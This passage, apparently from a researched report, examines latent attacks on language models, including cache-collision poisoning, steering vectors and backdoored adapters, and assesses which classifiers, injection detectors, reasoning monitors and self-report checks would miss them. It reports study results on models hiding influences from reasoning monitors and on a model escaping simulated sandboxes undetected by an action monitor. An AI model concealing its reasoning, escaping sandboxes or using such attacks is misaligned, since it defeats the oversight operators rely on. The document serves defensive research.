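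The system-prompt test comes closer to implanting a task than HijackKV's short wrong answers. The cached states come from a plain-language instruction, while the visible system prompt still contains the operator's original words. A real attacker would have to know those words exactly and get the colliding text's states cached before the genuine ones. On a popular service, frequent legitimate requests tend to keep the genuine states in the cache.

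OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.6 out of 10. The score is based on the assumptions that the attack is difficult, although Wu and colleagues put the computing cost of a successful attack at less than a dollar, and that its effect on the integrity of answers is limited. The assumption of limited effect looks too optimistic after the system-prompt test, because one altered system prompt could affect everyone who shares the cache.

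vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2 by using an unpredictable starting value that changes each time the engine runs. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, the American government's record of the flaw, advises all users to upgrade and lists no other workaround. With a secret starting value, an attacker can no longer find a collision in advance and would have to test guesses on the live service. Wu and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $88 million.

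Collisions remained possible in principle, so vLLM later advised services with several customers to use SHA-256, which is now the default. Wu and colleagues report that SHA-256 takes about ten times as long to compute as the old function, but adds only 100–200 nanoseconds per token. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, that is 1–2 milliseconds, far less than the time needed to recompute the states. SGLang avoids collisions by comparing the tokens themselves when it looks for a matching prefix.

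The same researchers contaminated a *semantic cache*, which stores finished answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough. On average, their planted entries matched 66% of customers' questions about cancelling a subscription. The system returns stored text without running the model, so this isn't latent task injection. Stored text is also easier to screen. When a small language model checked each stored answer before the system returned it, the rate fell to 27%.

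### Is anyone using these attacks?

The public records for CVE-2025-25183 show no known exploitation. OpenCVE includes an assessment from 12 February 2025 that lists exploitation as "none". Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) shows the same result and attributes the assessment to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. It also includes a forecast of about a 0.2% chance of exploitation in the following 30 days.

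These records are limited evidence. The assessment was made five days after the flaw entered the government's database and before the demonstration by Wu and colleagues, who have since released their code. Contamination would also be hard to discover afterwards, because an operator would need to have kept the attacker's request and noticed that it shared a passage or an identifier with the victim's.

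Neither HijackKV nor the attack on reasoning caches has been shown to work against a live service. Zhang and colleagues avoided production systems, Zhu and colleagues built their own test system, and Wu and colleagues used dedicated local servers to avoid harming anyone.

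## Which safeguards assume that attacks arrive as text?

A filter that reads only the victim's prompt can't detect HijackKV, because that prompt is ordinary text, but one that reads the attacker's earlier request might. How much a safeguard helps against a latent attack depends on what it inspects and when. Schwarz (2025) argues in *Unvalidated Trust* that many safeguards still assume operators can control risk by detecting explicitly harmful strings.

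The table sorts the main safeguards by what they inspect. "Untested" marks a gap in the evidence, not a failure.

| Safeguard | What it inspects | Where it assumes the attack enters | Tested against altered internal states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The prompt | In the prompt | Untested for changes to the protected model; steering one classifier changed its own verdicts |
| Perplexity filter | How predictable the prompt is | In the prompt, as unusual text | Untested |
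| Instruction hierarchy | The source of each message | In a lower-ranked message | Untested |
| Separation of data from instructions | Marks on each piece of text | In text marked as data | Yes, with caches translated from another model; much of the protection was lost |
| Prompt-injection detector that reads text | Documents and tool results | In those documents and results | Partly; one detector missed nearly all the stored text behind contaminated caches |
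| TaskTracker and similar detectors | Activations or attention | In text the model has just read | Untested |
| Output classifier | The answer, sometimes with the prompt | Anywhere, if the harm shows in the answer | Untested |
| Monitor of written reasoning | Reasoning, often with the agent's actions | Anywhere, if the cause or plan shows in the text | One exploratory test |

### Reading the prompt

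An input classifier is usually a separate language model that labels each request safe or unsafe before the main model answers. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares four such classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma 2. All four take only the raw text as input, so tampering with the main model's activations wouldn't change their labels.

This independence helps the defender when an attack has weakened the model's refusals, because the harmful request is still in the prompt. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested monitors on 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, four text classifiers flagged 76–99% of the blunt versions. Gemma 4 31B, the model they protected, refused nearly all of these. If steering had disabled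 its refusals, the classifiers would probably still have stopped most of the requests, though Karne didn't test this. The classifiers caught a smaller share of the requests the model was willing to answer than of those it refused.

Three other monitors in the study read Gemma's activations and had the same weakness. They are also less independent, because an attacker who altered those activations might change what the monitors read.

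A text classifier's verdict depends on its own activations as well as the text it reads. Karne steered a classifier called Qwen3Guard and, among requests that Gemma answered, raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100% without changing their text. This made the classifier stricter, so it doesn't demonstrate an attack. But an operator who relies on a classifier has to protect its internal states as well as the main model's. The classifier's weights need protection too, since Lelle's backdoored adapter made a classifier let injections through.

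A *perplexity filter* looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, the score is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. If every token had a probability of one in 10,000, it would be 10,000. Some jailbreaks contain jumbled strings produced by automated search, and these tend to score very high. A related defence, SmoothLLM, randomly changes characters in the prompt to break such strings. *AnchorKV* (2026) points out that SmoothLLM works at the surface of the prompt and doesn't address the model's internal computation.

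In a latent attack, the victim writes a normal prompt, so a perplexity filter finds nothing unusual in it. The filter might catch the jumbled text in a HijackKV attacker's request, but Zhang and colleagues tested only defences that work on the cache.

A provider could also score the model's answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used a closely related measure to check that a steered model's answers still read naturally. Such a check might reveal an attack that reduces the output to nonsense, but it probably wouldn't reveal endless repetition, which is easy to predict, or a fluent answer that promotes a brand.

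### Ranking instructions and marking data

An *instruction hierarchy* is a rule, trained into the model, about whose instructions win when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order OpenAI uses: system messages come first, then the developer's, then the user's, and last the results of tools such as web searches. The rule works down this ranking with a set of permitted answers, $A$, which at first contains every possible answer. If the next level's instructions allow only the answers in a set $R$, the permitted set becomes

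$$A_{\text{new}} = A \cap R$$

which contains the answers found in both sets. If there are none, $A$ stays as it was.

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No answer satisfies both, so the model should ignore the user's request.

The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts like this while another model kept writing new attacks against it. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks to the model. But every attack in the training data is a lower-ranked message. A steering vector isn't a message, so it has no rank, and the rule has no set $R$ to reject.

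The model has learned this rule and no separate program enforces it, so changes to the activations or weights could weaken it, as Xiong and colleagues suspected ordinary steering might. But some of the protection could survive. Llama 2's system message still limited harmful answers after Arditi and colleagues edited out the refusal direction. Guo and colleagues trained only against hostile text, not against changes to a model's internal states.

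Other defences mark which parts of the prompt are data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes several ways to do this. StruQ puts special delimiter tokens between instructions and data. Segment embeddings add a learned vector to each token to show its level in the instruction hierarchy. A third method rotates the vectors of data tokens, so the same word enters the model as a different vector when it is data. In two dimensions, for example, a quarter turn changes $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$.

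Unlike a text filter, segment embeddings and rotations mark vectors inside the model. But the system still assigns each mark to a token according to where the text came from. A vector that someone adds at a later layer has no token, so it never gets a mark.

Baser and colleagues tested this kind of defence directly, using translated caches. Meta-SecAlign is trained to ignore instructions in data, but this training was much less effective when the model received another model's translated states instead of the text.

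### Prompt-injection detectors

Detectors for indirect prompt injection focus on documents, emails and tool results, because outsiders can write them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites a case in which one crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. Operators often run a fast detector, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, on everything an agent reads and send suspicious items to a slower model for a second check.

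These detectors look for text that resembles an instruction, so one of them missed nearly all the stored answers behind Zhu and colleagues' contaminated reasoning caches.

*DriftNet* (2026) instead searches the log of an agent's run for signs of injection. It doesn't need access to the model's weights or activations, so it also works with closed models. In principle, it could detect strange behavior after a latent attack, because the log records the agent's actions. But it is designed to detect and locate injected text, and a latent attack would leave none in the log.

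### TaskTracker and task drift

TaskTracker (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) reads the model's activations, but it also assumes that the attack arrives as text. The paper, *Are you still on track!?*, defines *task drift* as a model's deviation from the user's instructions because of instructions in outside data. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page tells the model to write a poem, any move towards writing the poem counts as drift, even though the poem is harmless.

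TaskTracker takes two readings of the activation at the last token. The first comes after the model has processed only the user's task, $x_{\text{task}}$, and the second after it has processed the task and the outside text together, $x$. The detector works on the difference:

$$\Delta = h(x) - h(x_{\text{task}})$$

A *linear probe*, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, then labels this difference as clean or poisoned. The researchers trained probes on ordinary injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested them on jailbreaks and malicious instructions that were absent from the training data.

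The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned example a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best probes scored at least 0.99 on all six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. On the same test data, a TaskTracker probe for one model scored 0.996, Prompt Guard 0.974 and a commercial classifier 0.988. On a private collection of longer and more varied documents, the scores fell to 0.934 for TaskTracker, 0.728 for Prompt Guard and 0.959 for the commercial classifier. Retraining raised TaskTracker's score to 0.989.

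It isn't clear what the probes detect. Abdelnabi and colleagues mention task vectors as one possible explanation, but the signal might also come from simpler features of the text, such as where instructions appear. The drift was about as large whether or not the model carried out the injected task. But when one model was firmly instructed in the prompt to ignore any instructions in a harmless conversation, the drift fell to the level of clean text. So the signal depends partly on how the model treats the text, as well as on its wording.

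The method trusts the user's task and the model itself, and expects the attack to come between the two readings. Suppose someone adds the same steering vector $v$ during both readings, at the layer the detector uses. Then

$$\big(h(x) + v\big) - \big(h(x_{\text{task}}) + v\big) = h(x) - h(x_{\text{task}})$$

and the steering disappears from the difference. At later layers, the cancellation would no longer be exact, because those layers transform the vector differently in the two runs. A tampered adapter would also be present in both readings.

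If a cache were contaminated, the result would depend on whether TaskTracker used the stored states or computed new ones from the text. New states would be clean, so the detector would miss the contamination. The researchers also suggest saving computation by running the detector on a separate, smaller model, which would receive only the text, not the main model's states. They didn't test any of these cases, and TaskTracker might still detect some of them.

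### What followed TaskTracker

*Get my drift?*, the published version of the TaskTracker paper, appeared at a security conference in April 2025. Later detectors mostly look for the same kind of event. Attention Tracker checks whether attention shifts from the user's task to injected data, so it can work only when there is injected data to attend to. Its developers tested it on single exchanges, and *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) extends the testing to agents. Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes on tool results in many of its products, according to Kale and Vishwanath.

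High scores for such probes can be misleading. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe on an agent that operates a computer scored 0.998 on injections that appeared on the screen. Further checks suggested the probe might have been reacting to surface features, such as the amount of text on the screen. It scored only 0.71 and 0.77 on two other kinds of injection.

Kale and Vishwanath found a similar problem in six text-based agents. A classifier given only each moment's position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts scored 0.91–0.98 on the standard test. The usual probes also flagged a median of 80% of injection-free moments that matched an attack in every other way. Adding such moments and harmless look-alikes to the training data cut this to 17%, and the improved probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. These figures are for applications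 included in the training data, and in new applications the probes caught 82%.

Researchers have also shown that attackers who know about a detector of this kind can sometimes evade it.

All these probes were trained on text with and without injections. A steering vector or an altered cache might leave a different pattern, or none that the probes can detect. Reading activations could help a defender notice a latent attack, but only if the detector has learned to recognise such attacks.

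### Output classifiers

An output classifier reads the model's answer, so the cause of a harmful answer matters much less. If a model gives instructions for making a weapon, they appear in the text whether a jailbreak, a steering vector or a backdoored adapter caused them.

Herbster and colleagues overstate the limits of output classifiers when they write that input and output classifiers "cannot detect alignment shifts arising independently of user input". Output classifiers can detect such a shift when it produces visibly harmful text. The claim is more accurate for dishonesty, one of the traits they studied, because their test scenarios came with a record of what the model should have disclosed, and a classifier in a live service usually wouldn't have one.

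*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on a filter that compared each answer with a list of known secrets. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter worked regardless of what an attacker had persuaded the model to do. But matching known secrets is much easier than judging harm, because the operator can list the secrets in advance.

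*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system judged prompts and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look innocent on its own. Its replacement, an *exchange classifier*, reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for the earlier system, which had 13 in 695,000.

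The latest version of the system flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. They attacked through prompts, so these results don't measure how well the system handles altered internal states.

The system's first stage might also be exposed to attacks through activations. It is a linear probe on the protected model's activations, so someone who could change those activations might affect the probe too. Only exchanges that the probe flags go on to the second stage. A classifier that reads all the answers as text on a separate machine would avoid this dependence on activations, but would cost more to run.

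An output classifier can also rely too much on the prompt. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), nearly every harmful answer in typical collections is harmful from its first token, so a classifier can score well using the prompt alone. That shortcut would fail if a latent attack produced a harmful answer to an innocent question. *HaloGuard 2.0* introduces a classifier built to read the answer as it is generated. Researchers could test whether any output classifier would work against latent attacks by running it on harmful answers to harmless prompts.

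An output classifier doesn't help if the attacker can switch it off, and someone running an open-weight model can delete it. An intruder who can alter cached states but can't change the final answer or the software that checks it is in a much weaker position. Output classifiers are therefore most promising for hosted models, where the provider can run the check separately.

### Harm that looks ordinary

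Most output classifiers check for particular kinds of harm. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text in 13 categories covering harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The tool can detect dangerous instructions in polite language, but it has no category for unfairly recommending a job candidate.

A latent version of the CV attack could therefore pass such a classifier without disguising the answer, because many honest summaries also praise the candidate. The brand preference that Yan and colleagues planted is hard to detect for the same reason, since Coca-Cola is a normal answer to a question about soft drinks. In both cases, the evidence of tampering is in the pattern across many answers, or in a comparison with answers from a model known to be clean.

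Wrong facts are also hard for classifiers to catch. The altered medical advice in *BlockJack* was reasonable for mild chest pain but dangerous for the patient who had asked. An exchange classifier would at least have both the question and the answer, but it would need enough medical knowledge to detect the mismatch.

### Monitoring written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of a hidden influence or plan. Operators now commonly use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

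A model's reasoning can reveal influences that its answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that a monitor that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. In 11.8% of cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it, and the paper suggests that monitors may need to read activations to find these cases.

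*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tests how much the reliability of this monitoring depends on how an influence arrives. The researchers gave seven reasoning models everyday decisions, such as choosing a flight or rating a job applicant, and added an irrelevant detail that shifted the answer. In one version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal that it had done so. In the other, the detail appeared only as a passing remark.

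When the prompt contained the instruction, the monitor detected 60–94% of the shifts, because the models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning. With the passing remark, detection fell by 41–46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 points in a third. The researchers had told the monitor exactly which influence to look for, which made its job unusually easy. In one kind of task, ordinary attempts to reduce bias made detection worse. When the system prompt asked the model to focus on practical factors or to open its reasoning in a set way, detection fell from 16% to as low as 5%, but the detail still influenced the answers.

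A latent attack resembles the passing remark in that it gives the model no instruction to repeat in its reasoning, although the remark was still text in the prompt. The study also includes an exploratory test of activation steering, but Duzan and Stickland describe it as coarse and early, so it provides little evidence about influences that never appear as text.

The reasoning may also become less informative. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more without writing down its reasoning can also act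 on an implanted task while showing a monitor less of that reasoning.

Monitoring actions avoids this dependence on reasoning, and an agent must act to send a file to a stranger. But AISI also found weaknesses in this approach when it told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. Because the instruction to escape came as text, the result shows how well a model can hide a task from such a monitor, but not whether someone could implant that task through the model's internal states.

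## Can a model notice that its internal states were altered?

The monitors covered so far read a model's text, actions or activations from outside. An operator could also ask the model whether its internal states were altered. After a latent attack, the model computes its answers from the altered states, so its reply might reflect the change even if nothing in the prompt does. In this research, a model "detects" changes if it reports them more often when researchers have made them than when they haven't, which doesn't require the model to be aware of them in any human sense.

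### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran the basic experiment on Anthropic's Claude models. He made a steering vector for a single word, such as "bread", by comparing a model's activations when it was asked to talk about that word with its activations when it was asked about other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the vector while the model read and answered the question.

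A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before using the word for the concept, and then named the concept. Otherwise it could have worked out the concept by reading its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In one failure, with the vector for "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm.

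A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which researchers measure on trials with no injection:

$$\text{detection} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{injection}), \qquad \text{false alarms} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no injection})$$

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B, before any chat training, reported an injection in about 40% of trials that had one and 42% of trials that didn't. Its reports were therefore no help in telling whether an injection had occurred. The released Claude models had no false alarms in 100 trials.

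Injection might also make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and injection did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes". In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) first measured an apparent detection accuracy of up to 97% in Llama 3.1 8B, but then found that injection pushed the model just as strongly towards "yes" when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Yet the same model could identify which of ten sentences they had altered up to 88% of the time, which a bias towards "yes" can't explain.

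Lindsey's prompt also told the model what to look for. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 appeared to recognise the concept in 2 of 50 injection trials. An operator who wanted to use self-reports would therefore have to ask about tampering explicitly.

### Detection from cached states

Lindsey's injection continued while the model answered. In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues stopped the injection before the model answered, which makes their experiment the closest to an attack on a cache. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it built the cached states for an opening exchange with fixed wording, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without steering, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cached states.

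With no further help, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added a document to the prompt that explained how information travels through the cache and summarised Lindsey's results, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. These are the model's probabilities for its next word, averaged over nine concepts, not counts of written answers.

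The model's intermediate layers contained a signal of the injection even when its answer didn't report one. When the researchers applied the model's final output step to these layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58–62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three. They don't know why. One possibility is that chat training teaches models to deny having inner states.

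Detection depended heavily on the prompt's wording, in ways that are hard to predict, so an operator couldn't expect one security question to work on every model. The best balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean trials correctly passed, was 84%. That prompt asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and had meaningless filler text in place of the explanatory document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%, which is worse than guessing.

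The experiment also used meaningful concept vectors. Random vectors of the same size barely changed the answers, so a model might not report a cache full of random noise.

### Training models to detect steering

Training makes detection far more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect and name injected concepts. They trained on 500 concepts and tested on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the models gave a false positive on clean prompts.

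Their theory treats the ordinary variation in a model's activations as noise. How easily the best possible detector could find a vector $v$ of strength $\alpha$ then depends on

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

where $\Sigma$ describes that ordinary variation. In a simple case, suppose $v$ has length one and activations typically vary by 2 units in every direction. A strength of 4 gives a ratio of 2, while a strength of 1 gives 0.5 and is much harder to tell from noise. Gemma 2 9B showed a threshold of this kind, detecting none of the injections at strength 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

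The method failed in other conditions. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma 2 9B with injections a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported an injection on every clean trial. Llama 3 8B detected only 35% of injections at that depth. Hahami and colleagues got their best results in early layers, so detection isn't always harder there, but a detector trained for one layer can't be assumed to work at others. Gemma's accuracy fell to 70% when the surrounding text suggested a different concept from the injected one. The trained models also missed vectors that pointed in directions unlike those in their training.

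Training lowered Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge from 74% to 51%, and on school mathematics from 83% to 13%. Reducing the adapter's strength by a tenth recovered some of the loss without weakening detection. The Qwen models' scores fell less.

### Detection without resistance

Rivera and Africa tested whether models that detect steering also resist it, by steering each model towards a chosen wrong answer on 150 factual questions. The table shows how often each model detected injected concepts, and how often the steering produced the wrong answer, before and after detection training.

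| Model | Detection: before | Detection: after | Steered to wrong answer: before | Steered to wrong answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8% | 96% | 21% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 14% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0% | 50% | 33% | 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 43% | 33% | 43% |

All five models became easier to steer after training, partly because strong steering often made the untrained models produce nonsense, which doesn't count as the chosen wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer instead, which is arguably worse for a user than nonsense.

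Detection training also weakened refusal. Without steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, compared with 1% before training. When steered towards compliance, it complied 32–36 percentage points more often than the untrained version at every steering strength. Rivera and Africa suggest that models would need separate training to answer correctly despite an injection.

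Models sometimes resist steering without being trained to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant topics while they answered ordinary questions. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, with a much better answer. It recovered in 3.8% of trials, and in 14.8% when the prompt told it to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time without that instruction.

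These corrections depended largely on the text the model had already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did. After correcting itself, the steered model stayed on topic under continued steering better than its recent on-topic text could fully explain. But if a latent attack makes a model recommend one job candidate over another, the output stays on topic, so the model might have nothing to correct.

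### What do models detect?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) provides the strongest evidence that detection is more than an artefact. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B detected some injections with no false alarms when given any of several differently worded prompts that mentioned possible injections. When the prompt didn't mention injection, the models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms.

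The researchers traced the ability to *post-training*, the stage that turns a base model into a chat assistant. They tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Training the model to imitate example answers didn't produce reliable detection. That first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

In Gemma, researchers found two groups of features involved in the model's reports of injected vectors. "Gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. An injected vector activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is good causal evidence that the reports depend on an internal signal. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to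 63.8% but also raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%, so refusal training seems to suppress many correct reports.

A model may detect that its internal states were altered but have little information about what changed. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If Qwen could identify the injected concept even roughly, its wrong guesses should have been related to that concept.

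They think the model detects a disturbance and then guesses what it is. Correct guesses would come from the steering, which makes the injected word more likely as the answer goes on. When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but the right word appeared much less often. Some other results fit this explanation less well. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model could often pick the injected concept from a list of nine after the steering had ended, although it never picked cats or bread. They accept that this might show only that the concept persisted in the cache. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Gemma 3 27B detected and named concepts in 34.7% of trials, with 0.3% false alarms. When asked about its thoughts, it named the concepts more often than steering alone could explain. Other models in that study showed no such advantage.

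Lederman and Mahowald's controls also leave some doubt about detection. At one setting where Qwen often reported injections, it also said yes 29% of the time when asked if it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the real question, so a bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the whole effect, but it probably explains some of it.

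Models can also mistake an unusual prompt for an injection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) included trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B rarely raised false alarms on ordinary prompts, but they often reported an injection on these trials. Even when they were given the option to name the prompt as the cause, they couldn't reliably distinguish these prompts from injections. The simplest reading of all this evidence is that models have a real but crude signal that something is unusual, and post-training helps them report it.

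### Self-report as a security check

Self-report has the practical advantage of requiring only text access. A customer of a hosted model can't read its activations but can ask the model whether they seem normal. However, the evidence suggests that the model's answer would be of little use.

Attacks are presumably rare, so false alarms could far outnumber real ones. Suppose someone had tampered with 100 of every 100,000 conversations, and the model answered "yes" at the rates in *Latent Introspection*. It would flag about 40 of the 100 and raise about 800 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 21 would be real. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that strange but harmless prompts would add more false alarms. An operator's own steering could also set off the check.

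The tests also used vectors for single concepts, usually strong ones, rather than the kinds of changes attackers have made. A poisoned vector that weakens refusal, a contaminated passage in a cache or a backdoored adapter might produce a weaker signal or none. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports that an injected "pain" state changed models' behaviour and remained readable in their activations, yet almost none of the tests drew out more reports of it than matched controls did. In the one exception, the difference was 2.2 percentage points. The models could learn to name the state without error, so the lack of extra reports doesn't mean the information was absent.

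An outside classifier may detect alterations better than the model itself. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into the activations of the base version of OLMo 3 32B during one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The model was right 89.6% of the time when they injected the vector at the first layer and 37.7% when they injected it a few layers later. A linear probe on the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time for first-layer injections, though it had the advantage of labelled examples. A real attack would probably be harder to find, because the injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation.

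Self-reports are also hard to trust because they come from the system under suspicion. Rivera and Africa raised detection rates with small adapters, and a malicious adapter could presumably lower them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends treating self-reports as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings. That seems right when a model reports tampering, but a denial should count for almost nothing, since even untampered chat models give that answer by default.

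## Which protections work below the level of text?

A provider can check cached states directly for tampering, without relying on the model's own reports. It can also restrict access to them by limiting who may load components and by keeping customers' caches separate. These are ordinary computer security measures, and they work regardless of how the model interprets its prompt. Developers have also tried to make models more resistant by training them to behave well despite internal changes or by correcting their activations as they generate text.

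### Limiting who can change a model

Providers that offer adapters or steering can restrict access to a few administrators, as vLLM's developers recommend for adapters loaded at runtime. This keeps outsiders from installing a component, but it doesn't stop an administrator from installing a harmful one that looks useful.

Software can also limit what a component does once installed. Yan and colleagues found that steering libraries lack one such limit, a cap on a vector's length. A cap would block crude attacks, but probably not the poisoned vectors that covertly weakened refusal, since most of those were about as long as clean ones.

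Sharing sites could do more to vet vectors before anyone downloads them. According to Yan and colleagues, the sites don't verify who uploads a vector or test what it does to a model. Testing would reveal more than checking identities, but only if the tests covered the behaviour the attacker had chosen.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, a publisher computes its hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed this exact file, but the file could still be harmful.

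A developer's signature may not cover the file that people run. Many people who run models at home download a *quantised* copy, in which someone has rounded the weights to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that whoever does this rounding is usually not the model's developer. The developer signed the original weights, and a dishonest converter could validly sign a backdoored copy.

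A stronger check is to repeat the conversion. The quantised file is $Q = T(X; E)$, where $T$ is the conversion, $X$ the original weights and settings, and $E$ the computing environment, such as the compiler. A verifier runs the conversion again to get $Q'$ and accepts the file if

$$\text{hash}(Q') = \text{hash}(Q)$$

This works only if the publisher records $X$ and $E$. None of the 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined in August 2026 recorded the environment. In a trial on four repositories, the published details weren't enough to reproduce any of the main 4-bit files. After supplying two missing details, the researchers reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The main problem therefore seems to be poor record-keeping.

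Even an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the conversion. If someone had already tampered with the original weights, a correct conversion would produce the same compromised file every time, just as the poisoned example texts always produced the same poisoned steering vector.

Publishers also have to sign everything that affects the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and code distributed with them. Signing the whole bundle, and checking the signature when the model runs, would have prevented the attack in that study. By the same reasoning, a signature on the base model does not verify an unsigned adapter. If a user merges two signed files, neither signature covers the merged file.

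Signatures only help if someone checks them. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. An existing tool can enforce them automatically before a server starts, but only for servers the operator has labelled.

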